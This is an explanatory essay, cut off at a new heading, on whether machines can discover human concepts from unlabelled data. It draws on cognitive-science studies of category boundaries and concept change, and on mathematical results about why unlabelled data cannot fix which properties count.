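# Can AI systems discover human concepts from raw experience without supervision?

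## What it would mean for a machine to discover a human concept

People sort their experiences into kinds, such as cup, animal or heat. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued over where those kinds come from, and machine learning has made the question testable by experiment. Suppose a machine receives only raw experience, meaning camera pixels, sound or the results of its own actions, with no human words or labels. Would it arrive at the kinds that people use, and how could anyone tell?

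Five kitchen vessels illustrate most of the difficulty. Two are narrow cups with handles, two are wide bowls without handles, and the fifth is a wide soup bowl with a handle. A learner that picks up on handles will divide the first four exactly as people do, and so will a learner that picks up on width. They differ only on the soup bowl, which the first learner groups with the cups and the second with the bowls.

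### Concepts, boundaries and bias

A concept, in what follows, is whatever a person or machine uses to treat different things as the same kind. Its extension is the set of things it applies to. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, sets out the classical view, on which a concept is a list of properties that all its members share and nothing else does, together with Wittgenstein's well-known objection that most real concepts have loose boundaries and no such list. The boundary is the zone where people hesitate or disagree, and the soup bowl probably lies in it. (Experiments confirm that such zones exist: people disagree with each other, and with their own earlier answers, about whether an elevator is a vehicle.)

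A representation is the set of numbers that a model computes from an input and uses in further processing. Two numbers can represent each vessel. The first is 1 if it has a handle and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is 1 if it is wide and 0 if it is narrow. The cups are then (1, 0), the bowls (0, 1) and the soup bowl (1, 1). A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain what it observes. "Made for hot drinks" could be one, since the photographs don't show it but it would explain why handles and narrowness occur together.

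How similar are two vessels? Otsuka gives a simple measure, a weighted sum of their differences on each property:

$$d(a,b) = \sum_i w_i\,|x_i(a) - x_i(b)|$$

Here $x_i(a)$ is the value of property $i$ for object $a$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that property. The soup bowl differs from a cup only in width, so its distance from the cups is the weight on width. It differs from an ordinary bowl only in having a handle, so its distance from the bowls is the weight on handles. It therefore belongs with the bowls if width matters more and with the cups if handles matter more. The first four vessels don't determine the weights, because their handles and widths always vary together. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one setting of the weights over another that fits the data equally well. A general proof shows that unlabelled data cannot determine choices of this sort without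 further assumptions.

### Learning without labels

In supervised learning, a teacher supplies the right answers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on unsupervised learning, gives the example of a radiology student who looks at a mammogram, says whether it shows a tumour and then hears whether that was correct. A learner with no teacher can still group mammograms by their visual features, but the groups may or may not correspond to the presence of a tumour. The entry treats these as two ends of a continuum. The label can be treated as another feature, and learners then differ in how much weight they give to predicting it compared with the other features.

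In self-supervised learning, a kind of unsupervised learning, a program hides part of the data, such as part of an image or the next frame of a video, and the network learns to predict it. The training algorithm is an ordinary supervised one, with the hidden part as the correct answer, but this still counts as learning without labels because nobody has decided what the answers should be. For example, if the right half of a photograph of a cup is hidden, the correct answer is a patch of pixels with a handle in it. The patch doesn't specify that the object belongs with other cups and apart from bowls. If the network ends up treating cups alike, that grouping came from regularities in the pictures and from the network's inductive bias.

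### Three grades of discovery

Someone who claims that a machine has discovered the concept of a cup may mean any of the following.

1. Readable: a person who already has the concept can train a simple classifier, with labels, to read it out of the model's representation.
2. Marked off: the model treats cups as a unit without any labels, for instance as one cluster, or as one internal variable that does some work in its computation.
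3. Used as people use it: the model applies the concept where people do, gives divided answers where they are divided, extends it to new items as they would, and revises it when they do.

Evidence that a concept is readable is by far the easiest to get, and the usual tool is the linear probe. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a linear classifier to predict the correct labels from the activity at each layer of a network, without letting the probe's training alter the network. Such a probe learns $w$ and $b$ from labelled examples and computes a score $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the representation and a positive score might mean "cup".

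Three different probes can all classify the four ordinary vessels correctly. One uses only the handle, another uses only the width, and the third subtracts width from handle. On the soup bowl, they return "cup", "bowl" and a score of exactly zero, respectively. The model's representation was just a copy of the two measurements and grouped nothing, so the sorting was done by the person who supplied the labels. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes the same problem with photographs. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the labelled set, a classifier meant to find "basketball" may have found "orange".

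Neuroscientists met this problem earlier and call it "decoding from the retina". *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) explains that anything a late stage of processing reveals about an image must already be present at an earlier stage, so a powerful enough classifier could find cups in the signals of the eye. Nobody concludes from this that the retina recognises cups. This is one reason researchers keep probes linear, because a simple readout approximates what the next stage of the system could itself extract. The approximation is rough, since most steps in a modern network are not linear.

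Researchers have added controls. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the probe a second task with arbitrary labels, which it can do well on only by learning the labels itself. A good probe should do well on the real task and badly on the arbitrary one, which they call selectivity. This control guards against probes that memorise, but not against information that was already in the input. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) reports that probes could read certain remainders of numbers, well above chance, from a small language model with random weights and no training. It therefore recommends two further baselines, a random network and the bare input. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic in three language models, found that 1,445 of 1,620 candidate cases (89%) were readable and that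 the directions for different concepts overlapped heavily. Readability is weak evidence about any one concept when nearly everything is readable.

A probe that fails can mislead too. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, recount an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces did rather poorly, with 62 to 75% correct. When the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", accuracy reached 99% at the fourth layer. The colour of a piece follows from whose piece it is and whose turn it is, but only through an either-or rule that no weighted sum can express. The researchers had brought the spectator's concept, and the network's line fell somewhere else. (The better probe also needed labels, so on its own it does not establish that the network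 marks "mine" off as a unit.)

Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must become active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or altering it must remove or change the concept's effect on the model's predictions. This is a fair test of whether the model distinguishes the concept, provided that researchers locate the part without using labels for the concept.

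In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) found that attributes could be read from a network's representation even though the network did not seem to depend on them to name drawings. They gave five image networks drawings that combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two line styles, making 18 classes with invented names such as "dax". Probes for single attributes worked even on classes they had not seen before, with around 75% accuracy in the harder setting. Lovering and Pavlick then removed the direction that carried one attribute, such as layout, from the representation. Probes could mostly no longer find the layout, though they still found shape and line style. But the classifier that named the whole drawing still distinguished layouts far above chance. Lovering and Pavlick point out that their tool removes only linear information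 and that applying it repeatedly damaged every attribute at once. The result may therefore reflect a problem with the removal method rather than with the networks.

A model can form a concept that differs from the human one. Suppose a clustering program divides the five vessels into two groups, giving handles a weight of 3 and width a weight of 1. The soup bowl joins the cups, because its distance is 1 from the cups and 3 from the bowls. The program has formed a coherent concept without labels, and that concept matches the human one on the other four vessels. But if most people call the soup bowl a bowl, the program's concept is "thing with a handle" rather than "cup", and the program has no way to change it when people's usage changes.

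*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) lists among its field's misconceptions an argument that many researchers have relied on: people need concepts to do complex tasks, networks now do the same tasks, so networks must have acquired the same concepts. Freiesleben explains that a network can tell sweaters from shoes by their shape, by pleats and laces, by a fabric texture that people ignore, or by a background colour peculiar to the dataset, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs will not show which. He grants that features which carry over to new tasks cannot all be accidents of one dataset. He concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, and he suspects that more of the useful concepts are non-human than human. His evidence comes mostly from networks trained with labels, and he expects more of unsupervised ones.

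The boundaries between the grades need not be sharp. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025), writing about human minds, proposes that having a concept is a matter of degree, which depends on how much information it takes to select the concept relative to the concept's total information content. Applied to machines, this would suggest measuring how much a person still has to tell a model before it can pick out the cups. Needing only one labelled example would be impressive, while a model that needed ten thousand would have learned the concept mainly from the labels.

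### How raw is the experience?

"Without labels" describes the training signal. It leaves open how much human sorting is already in the data, and there the range is wide.

| Experience | What people have already contributed | With the vessels |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, sound, results of the learner's own actions | Little beyond the placing of the sensor and the making of the objects | A camera on a kitchen shelf |
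| Curated photographs | The choice of subject, the framing, often the list of kinds to collect | One cup, centred, on a plain table |
| Images paired with speech | Words, loosely timed to what is in view | "Do you want your cup?" while a cup is in view |
| Text | The concepts themselves, in every noun | "She drank from the cup" |

Even small amounts of human sorting may matter. Three of the networks that Lovering and Pavlick tested had already been trained on photographs, either with category labels (from ImageNet) or with captions. When colour perfectly predicted a drawing's class, these networks still went by shape about half the time in later tests. A preference for shape helps in learning human nouns. Networks without the earlier training did worse. We can't tell from this comparison whether the labels and captions produced the preference or whether the photographs alone would have.

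Text is the extreme case of data that already contains human concepts. A language model learns by predicting the next word, which makes it self-supervised on the definition above. But whoever wrote "cup" had already classified something as a cup, and a large body of text records billions of such decisions. A language model that uses the word flawlessly shows that a machine can recover human concepts from text written by people who already have them. That is a considerable achievement, but it does not by itself show that a machine can discover those concepts from raw experience.

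### A target that moves

So far "the human concept" has stood still, which human concepts do not. To say how they move, one needs a definition that allows for blur. The mathematician Émile Borel proposed in 1907, according to the vagueness entry of the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, that a smooth curve of probability should replace the yes-or-no line. Black (1937), in *Vagueness*, worked with the consistency with which people apply a word to an item, and noted that one could read this as the probability that the word applies. Along these lines, treat a concept as

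$$p_t(\text{word} \mid \text{item}),$$

the probability, at time $t$, that a person applies the word to the item. Degrees of truth would do nearly as well, since for a single concept both accounts assign a number from 0 to 1, as *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* (2020) observes. The order of the terms does matter. The reverse quantity, how likely an item is given the word, spreads thin for broad words, so that a given dog would score lower as an animal than as a dog, although it is fully both.

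A shift is a change in these probabilities that moves the boundary. In the encyclopedia's illustration, people's thresholds for calling a man tall centre on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so a man of 185 cm counts as tall with probability 0.84. If the centre rises to 185 cm, that probability drops to 0.5. The mix of items people encounter can also change without a shift. If shops fill with soup bowls that have handles, people see more borderline cases, but the boundary need not move. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) calls this kind of change virtual drift. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) instead defines a concept by the joint distribution of items and labels, so the influx of bowls would count as a change of concept.

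In a split, one concept becomes two. People who once called every wide vessel a "bowl" might start calling those with handles "soup mugs" instead, so that two curves cover the range that one used to cover. In a merge, two concepts become one. Linguists have defined both computationally. *That's sick dude!* (2014) groups a word's senses into clusters for two periods, measures how far the clusters overlap, and reports a split or a join when the overlap passes a set threshold. *A State-of-the-Art of Semantic Change Computation* (2018) objects that such splits and joins come more from the clustering algorithm than from the language, and proposes dropping both categories. Splits and joins between clusters inside a machine may also come more from the algorithm than from the machine's concepts.

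Words are also an imperfect stand-in for concepts. *Survey in Characterizing Semantic Change* (2024) gives the example of "plane", which acquired the sense of aeroplane after the 19th century. People began calling more things planes, but nobody started treating aircraft and flat surfaces as one kind of thing. To tell whether a concept has widened or a second concept has taken the same name, we have to look at what people do with the items besides naming them.

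If $p_t$ can change, then a machine can match "the human concept" only for a particular date, purpose and group of people. Freiesleben remarks that nobody had the concept of a smartphone a hundred years ago, and that people 100,000 years ago probably had rich concepts for hunting that no one now understands. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. This standard is easy to meet, because a machine's odd grouping might match a lost concept or one that only potters use. Purpose matters too, since someone stacking a cupboard may correctly group a soup bowl by its width, while someone carrying hot soup may correctly group it by its handle.

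People can have different concepts for the same word. A 16-year-old and a 50-year-old, for example, put the start of old age in different places, and averaging their answers hides that difference. If $p_t(\text{bowl} \mid \text{soup bowl})$ is 0.5, everyone might sometimes say "bowl" and sometimes not, or half of the people might always say "bowl" and the other half never. In the second case, a machine that gave the soup bowl exactly 0.5 would match the average but not any individual's concept.

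## How human concepts vary, shift, split and merge

### Blurred edges

People may disagree about how to classify a soup bowl because individuals are unsure or because two groups hold firm but different views. Researchers can distinguish these cases by asking the same people twice. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) gave 30 Princeton undergraduates 540 pairs of an item and a category, such as apple and fruit, and asked whether the item belonged. The students judged all the pairs again in a second session. A separate group of 24 rated how typical each item was of its category. The students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, about typical members (a chair as furniture) and unrelated items (a cucumber as furniture). They disagreed with each other about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends as furniture, and frequently changed their own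 answers about these items between sessions.

People disagree about what belongs to a concept partly because individuals waver and partly because they draw the line in different places. *Varieties of Natural Concepts* (Hampton, 2024), a review of the psychology of concepts, reports that people are generally more consistent with themselves than with each other. If wavering were the only cause of disagreement, people would contradict their own earlier answers as often as they contradict other people's.

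The linguist William Labov studied the edge of "cup" itself in 1973. He showed people drawings of vessels with different proportions and asked them to name each one. As the vessels got wider, people went over from "cup" to "bowl" gradually, with no width at which everyone switched. The curves, which Université Sorbonne Nouvelle's *Sémantique distributionnelle* reproduces as a teaching example, also moved with the context. People who imagined food in a vessel called it a bowl at widths where they would otherwise have said "cup". The chance that someone applies a word thus depends on the situation as well as the item, and the earlier definition of a human concept needs another term:

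$$p_t(\text{word} \mid \text{item}, \text{context}).$$

Hampton and colleagues (2012) found evidence that the borderline region between a concept's clear members and clear non-members has no sharp limits. If it did, a machine could be marked right or wrong everywhere outside that region. People should also be more consistent when they say whether an item is a clear case than when they say whether it is a member, but they were just as inconsistent. The method could detect a difference, because people did become more consistent about general-knowledge statements once they could set their uncertain answers apart.

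How people categorize something also depends on how the question is asked. In surveys Hampton describes, 54% of people agreed that a lift (elevator) is a vehicle, but 82% of another group agreed that it is a machine that is also a vehicle. Anything that is both a machine and a vehicle is a vehicle, so the second figure should not exceed the first. Likewise, 80% judged a desk lamp to be furniture, while 74% of a different group judged it to be a household appliance that is not furniture. People also accept that a child's car seat is a chair and that a chair is furniture, but they typically deny that the car seat is furniture.

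Hampton's explanation is that people merge the typical features of the two concepts and judge how well the item fits the result, rather than checking whether it belongs to both sets. If he is right, no single set, even one with a fuzzy edge, will reproduce all of these answers.

### Typicality and membership

In 1975, the psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis turned Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance into a measurement. They asked people to list the attributes of items in a category, such as fruit or furniture, and scored each item by how widely the other members shared its attributes:

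$$R(a) = \sum_{f \in F(a)} n_f$$

Here $F(a)$ is the set of attributes that people list for item $a$, and $n_f$ is the number of members of the category that have attribute $f$. For example, a teacup and a mug each have a handle, are narrow and are used for hot drinks. A paper cup is narrow and used for hot drinks, and a wide soup cup has only the handle. Each attribute is shared by three of the four vessels, so it adds 3 to the score of any vessel that has it. The teacup and mug score 9, the paper cup 6 and the soup cup 3, although no attribute is common to all four. Rosch and Mervis found that people rated the items with high scores as most typical.

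This result offers hope that a machine could find human categories unaided. Rosch's *Principles of Categorization* (1988), a reprint of an essay from the 1970s, argues that real categories follow bundles of attributes that occur together in the world people perceive. It contrasts them with the categories in Borges's invented encyclopedia, which include embalmed animals and animals that have just broken a flower vase. A learner without labels could in principle pick up the same bundles as people do. But the attributes in the 1975 study came from lists that adults wrote. A camera doesn't record attributes like "for hot drinks", so a machine that starts from pixels would have to find the attributes before it could find the bundles.

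Some human categories are organized around a goal rather than a bundle of correlated attributes. In work from 1983, Lawrence Barsalou studied categories that people make up for a purpose, such as things to take out of a burning house. A cat, a passport and a photo album share few attributes apart from being hard to replace. Barsalou found that people still judge some members of such categories to be better examples than others. In later work, he found that the best examples tend to be the ones that serve the goal best, rather than the ones that most resemble the other members. A learner might form such a category if it had a relevant goal, but it would have no reason to do so if it only collected correlated attributes.

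A concept can have more and less typical members and still have a sharp boundary. Hampton points out that some British citizens are more typical than others, although the law defines citizenship. In his model, an item's similarity to a concept is the weighted sum of the concept's typical features that the item has, and the item counts as a member when the sum is high enough. People disagree about membership near the threshold but agree that items well above it belong, even though typicality keeps rising with similarity.

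Ratings of typicality and category membership can even conflict. People rate whales higher for typicality as fish than for membership in the category, and they do the reverse with seahorses. Hampton interprets this as people deferring to biology on membership and judging typicality by resemblance. The pattern was different for artifacts. When experimenters changed a building's features step by step from those of a church to those of an art gallery, the chance that people called it a church fell steadily, and the chances of "church" and "art gallery" added up to about one. But people were reluctant to assign an imaginary animal with features of two species to either one. So a machine whose internal similarities change gradually from one kind to the next may classify buildings as people do, but not animals.

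### Different versions of the same concept

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count how many different concepts people have for the same word, such as "penguin". They recruited 1,799 people online and gave half of them ten animals and the other half ten American politicians. Each person had one target, such as "finch", and answered 36 questions of the form "which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Every question came up twice. People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, but two people picked at random were as likely to disagree as to agree.

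A clustering program then grouped people whose answers were alike. It preferred few groups over many, and it made allowance for the 12% of answers that people did not repeat. To estimate how many groups existed outside the sample, Marti and colleagues borrowed a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet caught. In its basic form, which they refined, it reads

$$\hat{S} = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

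where $S_{\text{obs}}$ is the number of groups found, $n$ the number of people, $f_1$ the number of groups with one person in them and $f_2$ the number with two. Suppose that 100 people fall into eight groups, of which four contain one person and two contain a pair. The estimate is 8 + 0.99 × 16/4, or about 12, so roughly four versions have escaped the sample. For the real words, Marti and colleagues arrived at ten to thirty versions at least, with more variation for politicians than for animals. The participants mostly overestimated how many others would agree with them.

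These numbers have several limitations. The 36 questions covered every pair of the other nine animals, so some had no obvious answer, such as whether a whale or a dolphin is more like a finch. The repeated questions came within one sitting, so people may have remembered their first answers. Most importantly, the experiment measured what people think finches resemble, and two people can disagree about that and still pick out the same birds as finches. A second experiment, on features, has the same limitation. According to Medical Xpress (2023), people disagreed about whether seals are graceful, but they don't need to agree on that to recognise a seal. Marti and colleagues have shown that people associate different features and similarities with the same word, but people may still largely agree on which things the word applies to.

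That distinction matters for a common reply to this evidence, that human concepts have a stable core and vary only at the edges. McCloskey and Glucksberg's results support the reply as far as category membership goes. Almost anyone would say a machine was wrong if it didn't count chairs as furniture.

Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, tested the reply more directly. They had 253 people adjust cartoon faces, one feature at a time, to look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible, with each person starting from the face the previous person had left. Another 684 people used sliders to rate 1,028 of these faces for six emotions. When the researchers combined the ratings into positive and negative scores, people differed most over the ambiguous faces, as the reply predicts. The average distance between two raters was 0.88 for those faces,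 against 0.72 for the happy faces and 0.71 for the sad ones. But happiness ratings varied more for the clearly happy faces than for the ambiguous ones, even after the researchers corrected for differences in how people used the slider.

People can all agree that a face is happy but differ over how happy it is. They agree much more on which clear cases belong to a concept than on how strongly it applies or what else they associate with it. A machine could match people on the clear cases but not on how strongly the concept applies or what it is associated with, or the reverse.

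### Different languages, different lines

Variation between languages is easier to see because it shows up in the names. In 1999, the psychologist Barbara Malt and colleagues asked speakers of American English, Mandarin Chinese and Argentinian Spanish to name 60 household containers and sort them by similarity. The three groups sorted the containers similarly but named them quite differently. For example, Chinese speakers mostly used one name for objects that English speakers divided between "bottle" and "jar".

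The agreement that Malt and colleagues found seems to conflict with the disagreement that Marti and colleagues found among speakers of a single language. The results probably differ because Malt and colleagues compared groups, and averages over many people can agree closely while individuals differ. Even so, a machine that sorted the containers as people do, but did not separate bottles from jars, would have failed only to learn a distinction that English makes.

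Do the lines that languages draw follow any common principle? For colour, Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues proposed one in 2018. A language with a separate word for every shade would be very precise and very hard to learn and use, while a language with one colour word would be easy and useless. They described the best compromises between these extremes as the naming systems that minimise

$$I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U).$$

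$M$ is the colour the speaker has in mind, represented as a slightly blurred region of colour space. $W$ is the word the speaker chooses, and $U$ is the colour in the world that the listener has to work out. Each $I$ is an amount of information in bits. The first measures how much detail about the colour the speaker puts into the word, and the second measures how much the word tells the listener. $\beta$ sets the weight given to precision.

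The team compared these ideal systems with English and with 110 languages from the World Color Survey, a collection of colour names from mostly unwritten languages. The real systems came close to the theoretical limit. Categories in the ideal systems have soft edges and split gradually as $\beta$ rises. A new colour term first appears weakly in a region that older terms still cover.

This is perhaps the best argument that human categories can be derived without copying them from people. But the derivation starts from a model of human colour perception and assumes a need to communicate. It also yields a range of good systems, one for each value of $\beta$. A machine that arrived at a four-colour system would match some languages but not English.

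### When examples become rare

People often move the boundaries of their concepts when the mix of items they see changes, though in principle an influx of soup bowls with handles need not move the boundary of "bowl". Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) report seven studies of this effect in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. In the first study, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each was blue. Initially, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, that share then fell in steps to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students for whom the share stayed at half did not make this change.

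The effect was hard to prevent. It still appeared when the experimenters told students in advance that blue dots would become less common, and when they asked students to be consistent and offered $10 to the five who were most consistent. It also appeared when the drop in blue dots was sudden. When blue dots became more common instead, the category narrowed.

The same happened with more complex concepts. In one study, 48 students looked at 800 computer-generated faces, and as threatening faces became rare, they began to see threats in faces they had earlier judged harmless. In another, participants acted as an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. Once unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

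However, older research on rare targets found the opposite. In simulated airport screening, people who seldom see a weapon become less willing to call an ambiguous object a weapon. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the difference to feedback. They analysed data from 51 people who judged whether dots were blue as the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. Each person did this both with and without being told after each answer whether it was correct. Without feedback, their category of blue widened, as Levari and colleagues had found earlier, but it narrowed when they got feedback.

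Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only that they are saying "blue" less often, and compensate by saying it more. Feedback lets people notice their errors, and when nearly all dots are purple, most errors consist of calling a purple dot blue, so they become more cautious about using the word. Feedback here works like the labels in supervised learning, because the experimenters decide what counts as blue. The same stream of dots thus leads people to shift their boundary in opposite directions with and without feedback, so a machine meant to match human behavior has a different target in each condition. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had done the feedback task first did not widen their category when the feedback stopped, so earlier experience also matters.

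All of this happened within single sessions, and the participants in most of Levari and colleagues' studies were students at one university. Their paper opens with changes over much longer periods. A 1960 dictionary defined aggression as an unprovoked attack or invasion, and people now apply the word to things like making too little eye contact. A decline in attacks may have contributed to that change, but so may changes in law, politics and psychology, and an experiment with a few hundred dots can't separate these causes.

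### Splits and merges

Wider and narrower boundaries leave the list of concepts as it was. Developmental psychologists and historians of science have described deeper changes, in which the list itself changes. The standard example is heat. A cup of tea at 80 °C is hotter than a bath at 40 °C, but the bath will melt far more ice. The heat that water gives up as it cools is

$$Q = m\,c\,\Delta T,$$

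with $m$ the mass, $\Delta T$ the fall in temperature and $c$ a constant for water. As they cool to freezing point, 250 grams of tea and 100 kilograms of bathwater give up heat in the ratio of 0.25 × 80 to 100 × 40, which is 1 to 200. Someone with a single concept that covers both temperature and quantity of heat will go wrong in a case like this. Marianne Wiser and Susan Carey argued in 1983 that the experimenters of a seventeenth-century academy in Florence were in this position, although they owned thermometers and used them with care. According to Hampton, people did not easily arrive at the distinction, and children need extensive education to form a correct understanding of the physical world.

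Weight and density follow a similar course. In 1985, Carol Smith, Carey and Wiser reported that young children asked which of two objects was made of the heavier kind of stuff were swayed by the objects' total weight. For these children, "heavy" seems to cover both "heavy" and "heavy for its size". Carey also described concepts merging. Young children treat animals and plants as quite different and often deny that plants are alive. Later, as they learn how bodies work, they group both as living things.

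Such children might lack only a word rather than a concept. A child could have two concepts and call both "heavy", just as English speakers call both aircraft and flat surfaces "planes". The argument for a single concept is that the children make mistakes that someone with both concepts would not make, whatever words they used. These mistakes are good evidence, but researchers are still inferring concepts from behaviour, and they would have to do the same with a machine.

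In *Learning incommensurate concepts*, Clatterbuck and Gentry describe bootstrapping, Carey's proposal for how people get from one concept to two. The learner first picks up new words and the relations between them and only later works out what they stand for. A physics student may learn that force equals mass times acceleration while still thinking of mass as something like bulk. To make sense of how the equation relates the three quantities, the student may end up with a new concept of mass as resistance to acceleration. Critics object that the proposal leaves the crucial step vague. If it is even roughly right, though, people got some of their most useful concepts with the help of sentences and equations that others had already written, not from raw experience alone.

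### Changes by decision and by drift

People sometimes change the boundaries of a concept by formal decision. In 2006, the International Astronomical Union voted on a definition of "planet" that required a body to have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, and Pluto became a dwarf planet although Pluto itself had not changed. Marti and colleagues recall an 1893 case in which the US Supreme Court decided that a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes. A machine could not have predicted either decision just by observing Pluto or tomatoes. Hampton argues more generally that the authority behind a concept varies. Some concepts depend on the facts as experts understand them, some on the usage of a community, and some only on one person's experience.

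Researchers can measure slower changes using old books and newspapers. William Hamilton and colleagues did this on a large scale in 2016. They took texts from successive decades and, for each decade, had a program represent every word as a list of numbers based on the words that occurred near it. They then aligned the lists across decades and measured how much each word's list had changed. They concluded that frequent words change more slowly than rare ones and that words with many senses change faster.

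A year later, Haim Dubossarsky and colleagues ran this kind of measurement on a control text, rearranged so that no word could really have changed between periods. Much of the same pattern still appeared, and they concluded that the link with frequency came largely from the way the programs represent words. Their criticism undermines the supposed laws but doesn't cast doubt on historical change itself, since anyone can look up what "aggression" meant in a 1960 dictionary. Researchers who look for such changes in a machine have no dictionary to check against.

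### What a fair test must allow for

To test whether a machine trained only on pictures has found the categories people use for kitchen vessels, researchers would do best to measure first how consistently people apply those categories. They could ask people to sort several dozen vessels, most of them ordinary and some borderline, on two different days for the same stated purpose. A machine cannot be expected to predict a person's answers better than that person's own earlier answers do, and it is enough for it to agree with people as well as they agree with each other. People hardly differ on the ordinary vessels, so the machine should match their answers closely there.

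Participants would have to sort the vessels before naming them, and at least some should speak languages that divide the vessels differently. Otherwise the test would penalise the machine for not knowing English. The people and the machine should also see the same mix of vessels in the same order, and either both or neither should receive corrections, since what people see and whether they are corrected both affect where they draw boundaries. For concepts such as heat and density, the machine should be compared with people who have never had a physics lesson. The Florentine experimenters did not manage to separate heat from temperature even with thermometers, so the test should not require a machine to do so by watching kettles.

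Such allowances can also make a test worthless. Speakers of a single language hold ten or more versions of a common concept, so almost any grouping will resemble somebody's. Researchers therefore need to fix the date, purpose and group of people before they look at the machine's groups. They can also use an untrained network, as with probes, or random groups as a baseline, and the test is too easy if either one passes.

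## What can be proved about learning concepts from unlabelled data

The first four kitchen vessels left open whether handles or widths should count for more. Several mathematical results show that more data of the same kind would not be enough to settle this, even if a learner had millions of vessels and every conceivable measurement. Other results identify extra information that would help, though a machine cannot always get it without a person.

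### Counting shared properties

Suppose a learner treats all properties as equally important and measures how similar two things are by counting the properties they share. In the 1960s, the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that every pair of different things would then be equally similar. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it makes an ugly duckling and a swan as similar as two swans.

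The proof works by counting. Take a cup, a soup bowl and an ordinary bowl, and let a property be any way of dividing them into things that have it and things that lack it. Each vessel can either have or lack a property, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible properties. The cup and the soup bowl share exactly two, one that only they have ("has a handle") and one that all three vessels have. But the cup and the ordinary bowl also share exactly two, because "is not a soup bowl" counts as a property.

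In general, $n$ distinguishable objects have $2^n$ possible properties. Any two objects share $2^{n-2}$ of them, and each of the two has another $2^{n-2}$ that the other lacks. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, measures resemblance as the share of two objects' properties that they have in common, which comes to

$$\frac{2^{n-2}}{2^{n-2}+2^{n-2}+2^{n-2}} = \frac{1}{3}$$

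for every pair. More measurements don't help, because they raise $n$ and leave the ratio at one third.

Anyone who replies that "is not a soup bowl" is not a real property has to say which properties are, and that is surprisingly hard. The philosopher David Armstrong accepted combined properties, such as "has a handle and is wide", but not either-or properties, such as "has a handle or is wide". Blumson shows that this rule leaves each object with only one property. "Has a handle" is logically equivalent to "has a handle, or has a handle and is wide", which is an either-or property, so the rule excludes it. Two different objects then share no properties, so every pair has a resemblance of zero instead of one third.

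Blumson's own solution is to keep all the properties but weight them differently, as in the distance measure for the five vessels. "Red or orange", for example, should get more weight than "yellow or purple", because red and orange things look alike. Philosophers disagree about where the weights come from. David Lewis thought some properties are objectively more natural than others, while Nelson Goodman thought the weights reflect what matters to us. A machine might arrive at people's weights by studying the world if Lewis was right, but it would also need something like people's interests if Goodman was.

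Psychologists have also proposed that human perception supplies the weights. *Respects for Similarity* grants that the explanation would then lie in the constraints of the perceptual system rather than in similarity itself. But it argues that similarity is too flexible to be determined by perception alone, and that the process of comparing two things also helps determine which respects count. On either account, a neural network attached to a camera would give respects the same weights as a person does only if it happened to perceive or compare things in a similar way.

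Watanabe's theorem is limited because it counts possible properties but doesn't account for how often they occur together. A learner that notices that most narrow vessels have handles has information the theorem leaves out.

### Independent causes

One popular approach is to assume that a few causes, which vary independently, produce everything the learner observes. A photograph of a vessel might result from the vessel's width, handle size and colour, and from the lighting. A learner that worked back from the pixels to these causes would have found several human concepts without labels. This can work only if the causes are identifiable, meaning that the data determine them under stated assumptions, except for harmless changes such as their order or units.

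The causes are identifiable in simple cases. Two microphones in a room with two speakers record two different weighted sums of the voices. Independent component analysis can recover the voices if they are statistically independent and don't follow a Gaussian distribution (bell curve). But pixel values are not weighted sums of a cup's width and the lighting. When a cup gets wider, its edge moves and some pixels change abruptly from background to cup.

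If the causes can combine in any way at all, the data always admit infinitely many solutions. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed how to construct whole families of them, and followed this with a journal article in 1999. The basic trick goes back to a 1952 construction by Georges Darmois, which the review *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains. Suppose a learner measures the width $x_1$ and height $x_2$ of many vessels. The two are correlated, but the learner can define a new quantity

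$$z = P(\text{height} < x_2 \mid \text{width} = x_1),$$

the share of equally wide vessels that are shorter than this one. At every width, $z$ takes values evenly between 0 and 1, so a vessel's width gives no clue to its $z$. Width and $z$ are therefore independent, and together they contain everything that width and height did.

The learner could just as well have started with height and then computed the share of equally tall vessels that are narrower, or started with an arbitrary mixture of width and height. Every starting point yields a different pair of independent quantities, so the learner cannot identify the true causes from independence alone.

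### A rotation that leaves no trace

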